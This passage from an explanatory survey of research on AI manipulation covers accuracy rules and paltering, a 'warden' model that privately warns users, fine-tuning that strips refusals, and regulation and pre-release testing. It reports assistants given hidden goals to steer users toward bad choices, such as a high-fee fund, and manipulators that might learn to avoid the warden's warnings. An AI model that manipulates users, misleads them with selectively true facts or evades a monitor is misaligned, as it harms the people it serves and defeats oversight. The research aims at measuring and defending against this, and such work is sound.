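The rule cut the harmful effect by roughly two-thirds and had little effect on the helpful one. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to conversations in which the model stopped promoting the theory. This happened 14.8% of the time, often because the model set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points on average. If *e* is the effect of the remaining conversations, then

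$$4.55 \approx 0.852\,e + 0.148 \times (-14.4), \qquad e \approx 7.8$$

Even if the model had promoted the theory every time, the rule would probably have reduced the effect from 11.9 points to about 7.8. Weaker arguments therefore account for about 4 of the 7 points by which the effect fell, and the model's switching sides accounts for about 3.

It did not remove the effect entirely, because a persuader can mislead people with true statements by picking only the suspicious facts, leaving out the context or placing two facts side by side to suggest a connection. This is called paltering. In the first two experiments, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the theory by about 11 points. Fact-checking each sentence would miss this, because every sentence can be true while the overall impression is false.

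An accuracy rule also depends on the model having the facts, and a model has no information about events after its training data ends unless someone supplies it. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) addressed this problem in a chatbot built to discuss the July 2024 shooting in Butler, Pennsylvania, by giving it a list of confirmed facts compiled from several major news outlets. In the first experiment, this list was the chatbot's only information about the event. Without such a list, a model could try to follow the rule and still repeat a false rumour, or dismiss a true report because it was absent from its training data.

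### A second model that warns the listener

Refusals and accuracy rules have to be built into the persuader, but *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a safeguard on the listener's side. A second model, the warden, reads the conversation and, after each message from the assistant, either stays silent or sends the user a private warning. It can't block or edit anything, and the user can ignore its advice.

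In the main experiment, 120 people discussed four decisions with an assistant: whom to hire, which files to share with a coding program, which business strategy to present, and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, chosen at random, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as steering the user to a fund with a high broker's fee. It achieved its goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The rate fell by 38 to 45 percentage points for three of the decisions but by only 19 for the hiring decision, where the drop was not statistically significant.

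The warden can work even if it is less capable than the manipulator. In the experiment with people, it was an older and weaker model from the same family. In simulations with model listeners, across 14 scenarios and seven model families, manipulators succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with the weakest wardens and 10.8% with wardens as capable as the manipulator.

Giving manipulators a profile of the listener's personality and knowledge did not reliably help them, either with people or in the simulations. With people, the profile seemed to help in one scenario and hurt in another, but the experiment was too small to tell whether these differences were real. Current models may not be good at using such information, which would fit the evidence that they adapt more to the topic than to the listener.

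The warden's main drawback is false alarms. Honest assistants also became less successful when it was present, by 8.6 points with people and 14.8 points in the simulations. Some of this caution was reasonable. In the file scenario, people often offered to share a few specific files instead of a whole folder. But in the investment scenario, the warden sometimes treated honest advice about the best expected return as possible manipulation.

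Whether a warden does more good than harm therefore depends on how common manipulation is. Let *m* be the share of conversations in which the assistant is manipulative, and suppose that a manipulated decision is *k* times as bad as one spoiled by a false alarm. Using the results with people, a warden is worthwhile if

$$35.0\,k\,m > 8.6\,(1-m)$$

If a manipulated decision and a false alarm are equally bad (*k* = 1), a warden is worth using only if at least 20% of conversations are manipulative. In the experiment, half were. If only 1% of conversations are manipulative, a manipulated decision has to be about 24 times as bad as a false alarm. That might be true of handing over a password or life savings, but not of choosing a fitness tracker. Wardens therefore seem best suited to high-stakes decisions and to conversations with strangers.

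The manipulators in this study were ordinary models with a hidden instruction. A manipulator trained against a warden might learn to avoid triggering its warnings, just as the prosecutors trained with penalties may have learned to avoid their judge's labels.

### Models that anyone can download

All these safeguards are weaker when the manipulator runs a downloaded model on their own computers, because anyone with the necessary skill can retrain the model to undo the refusals its developer trained into it. Retraining can also remove the safeguards of a model that can't be downloaded, as Kowal and colleagues showed with GPT-4o, using OpenAI's service for customizing models. A company that runs such a service can monitor it and close accounts, but it can't recall a model that people have already copied.

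An accuracy rule in the instructions is even easier to remove, because whoever runs the model writes the instructions. The rule helps an honest organization avoid misleading people by accident. To restrain a dishonest one, the developer would have to train the model to be accurate, and retraining could undo that too.

The warden has an advantage here because it doesn't need the manipulator's cooperation. A user could run one on a phone or laptop, which would also keep the conversation private. In the simulations, Gemma 3 4B, a downloadable model with only four billion parameters, was among the wardens that best balanced stopping manipulation with avoiding false alarms. But somebody has to install the warden, and the people most at risk may be the least likely to do so.

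Downloadable models are not necessarily less careful as released. Llama 3.3 was the worst at obeying a ban on manipulation in the inbox task, but it was also the only one of the six models that did not reason before answering, which may be why. OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS-120B nearly always refused to play the con artist seeking donations. The difference from closed models is that its users can remove this tendency to refuse.

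### Laws and developers' own tests

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but, as Akbulut and colleagues explain, only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. According to Dementaviciute and colleagues, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code under the Act, lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that providers of the most capable models commit to assessing.

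The focus on significant harm is difficult to apply before a model's release. Researchers can't ethically cause serious harm in an experiment, so they measure small changes in belief or spending and guess what these would mean outside the experiment. Akbulut and colleagues therefore argue that manipulative behavior should also count, since a developer can observe it before release. They add that small harms to individuals can become a large harm to society. An assistant that persuaded each of its users to buy a slightly worse product might not seriously harm any of them, but the total cost to them could be large.

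Google DeepMind tests its models for manipulation before release. It published results for Gemini 3 Pro in the model card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, and in a report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Akbulut and colleagues later described the methods in detail and also reported how often the model used manipulative tactics. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also mention manipulation or related concepts in their public documents.

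A model may not follow its developer's written policy. Kowal and colleagues compared the harmful arguments in their test with the developers' published policies and found that models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had produced text that clearly broke them.

Refusals can lower a model's score on a manipulation test, so the right test depends on who will run the model. If only the developer runs it, a test that includes refusals fairly reflects what users will encounter, as long as the developer maintains the safeguards. If people can download the model, it is more important to test how well it manipulates people after someone has removed the safeguards.
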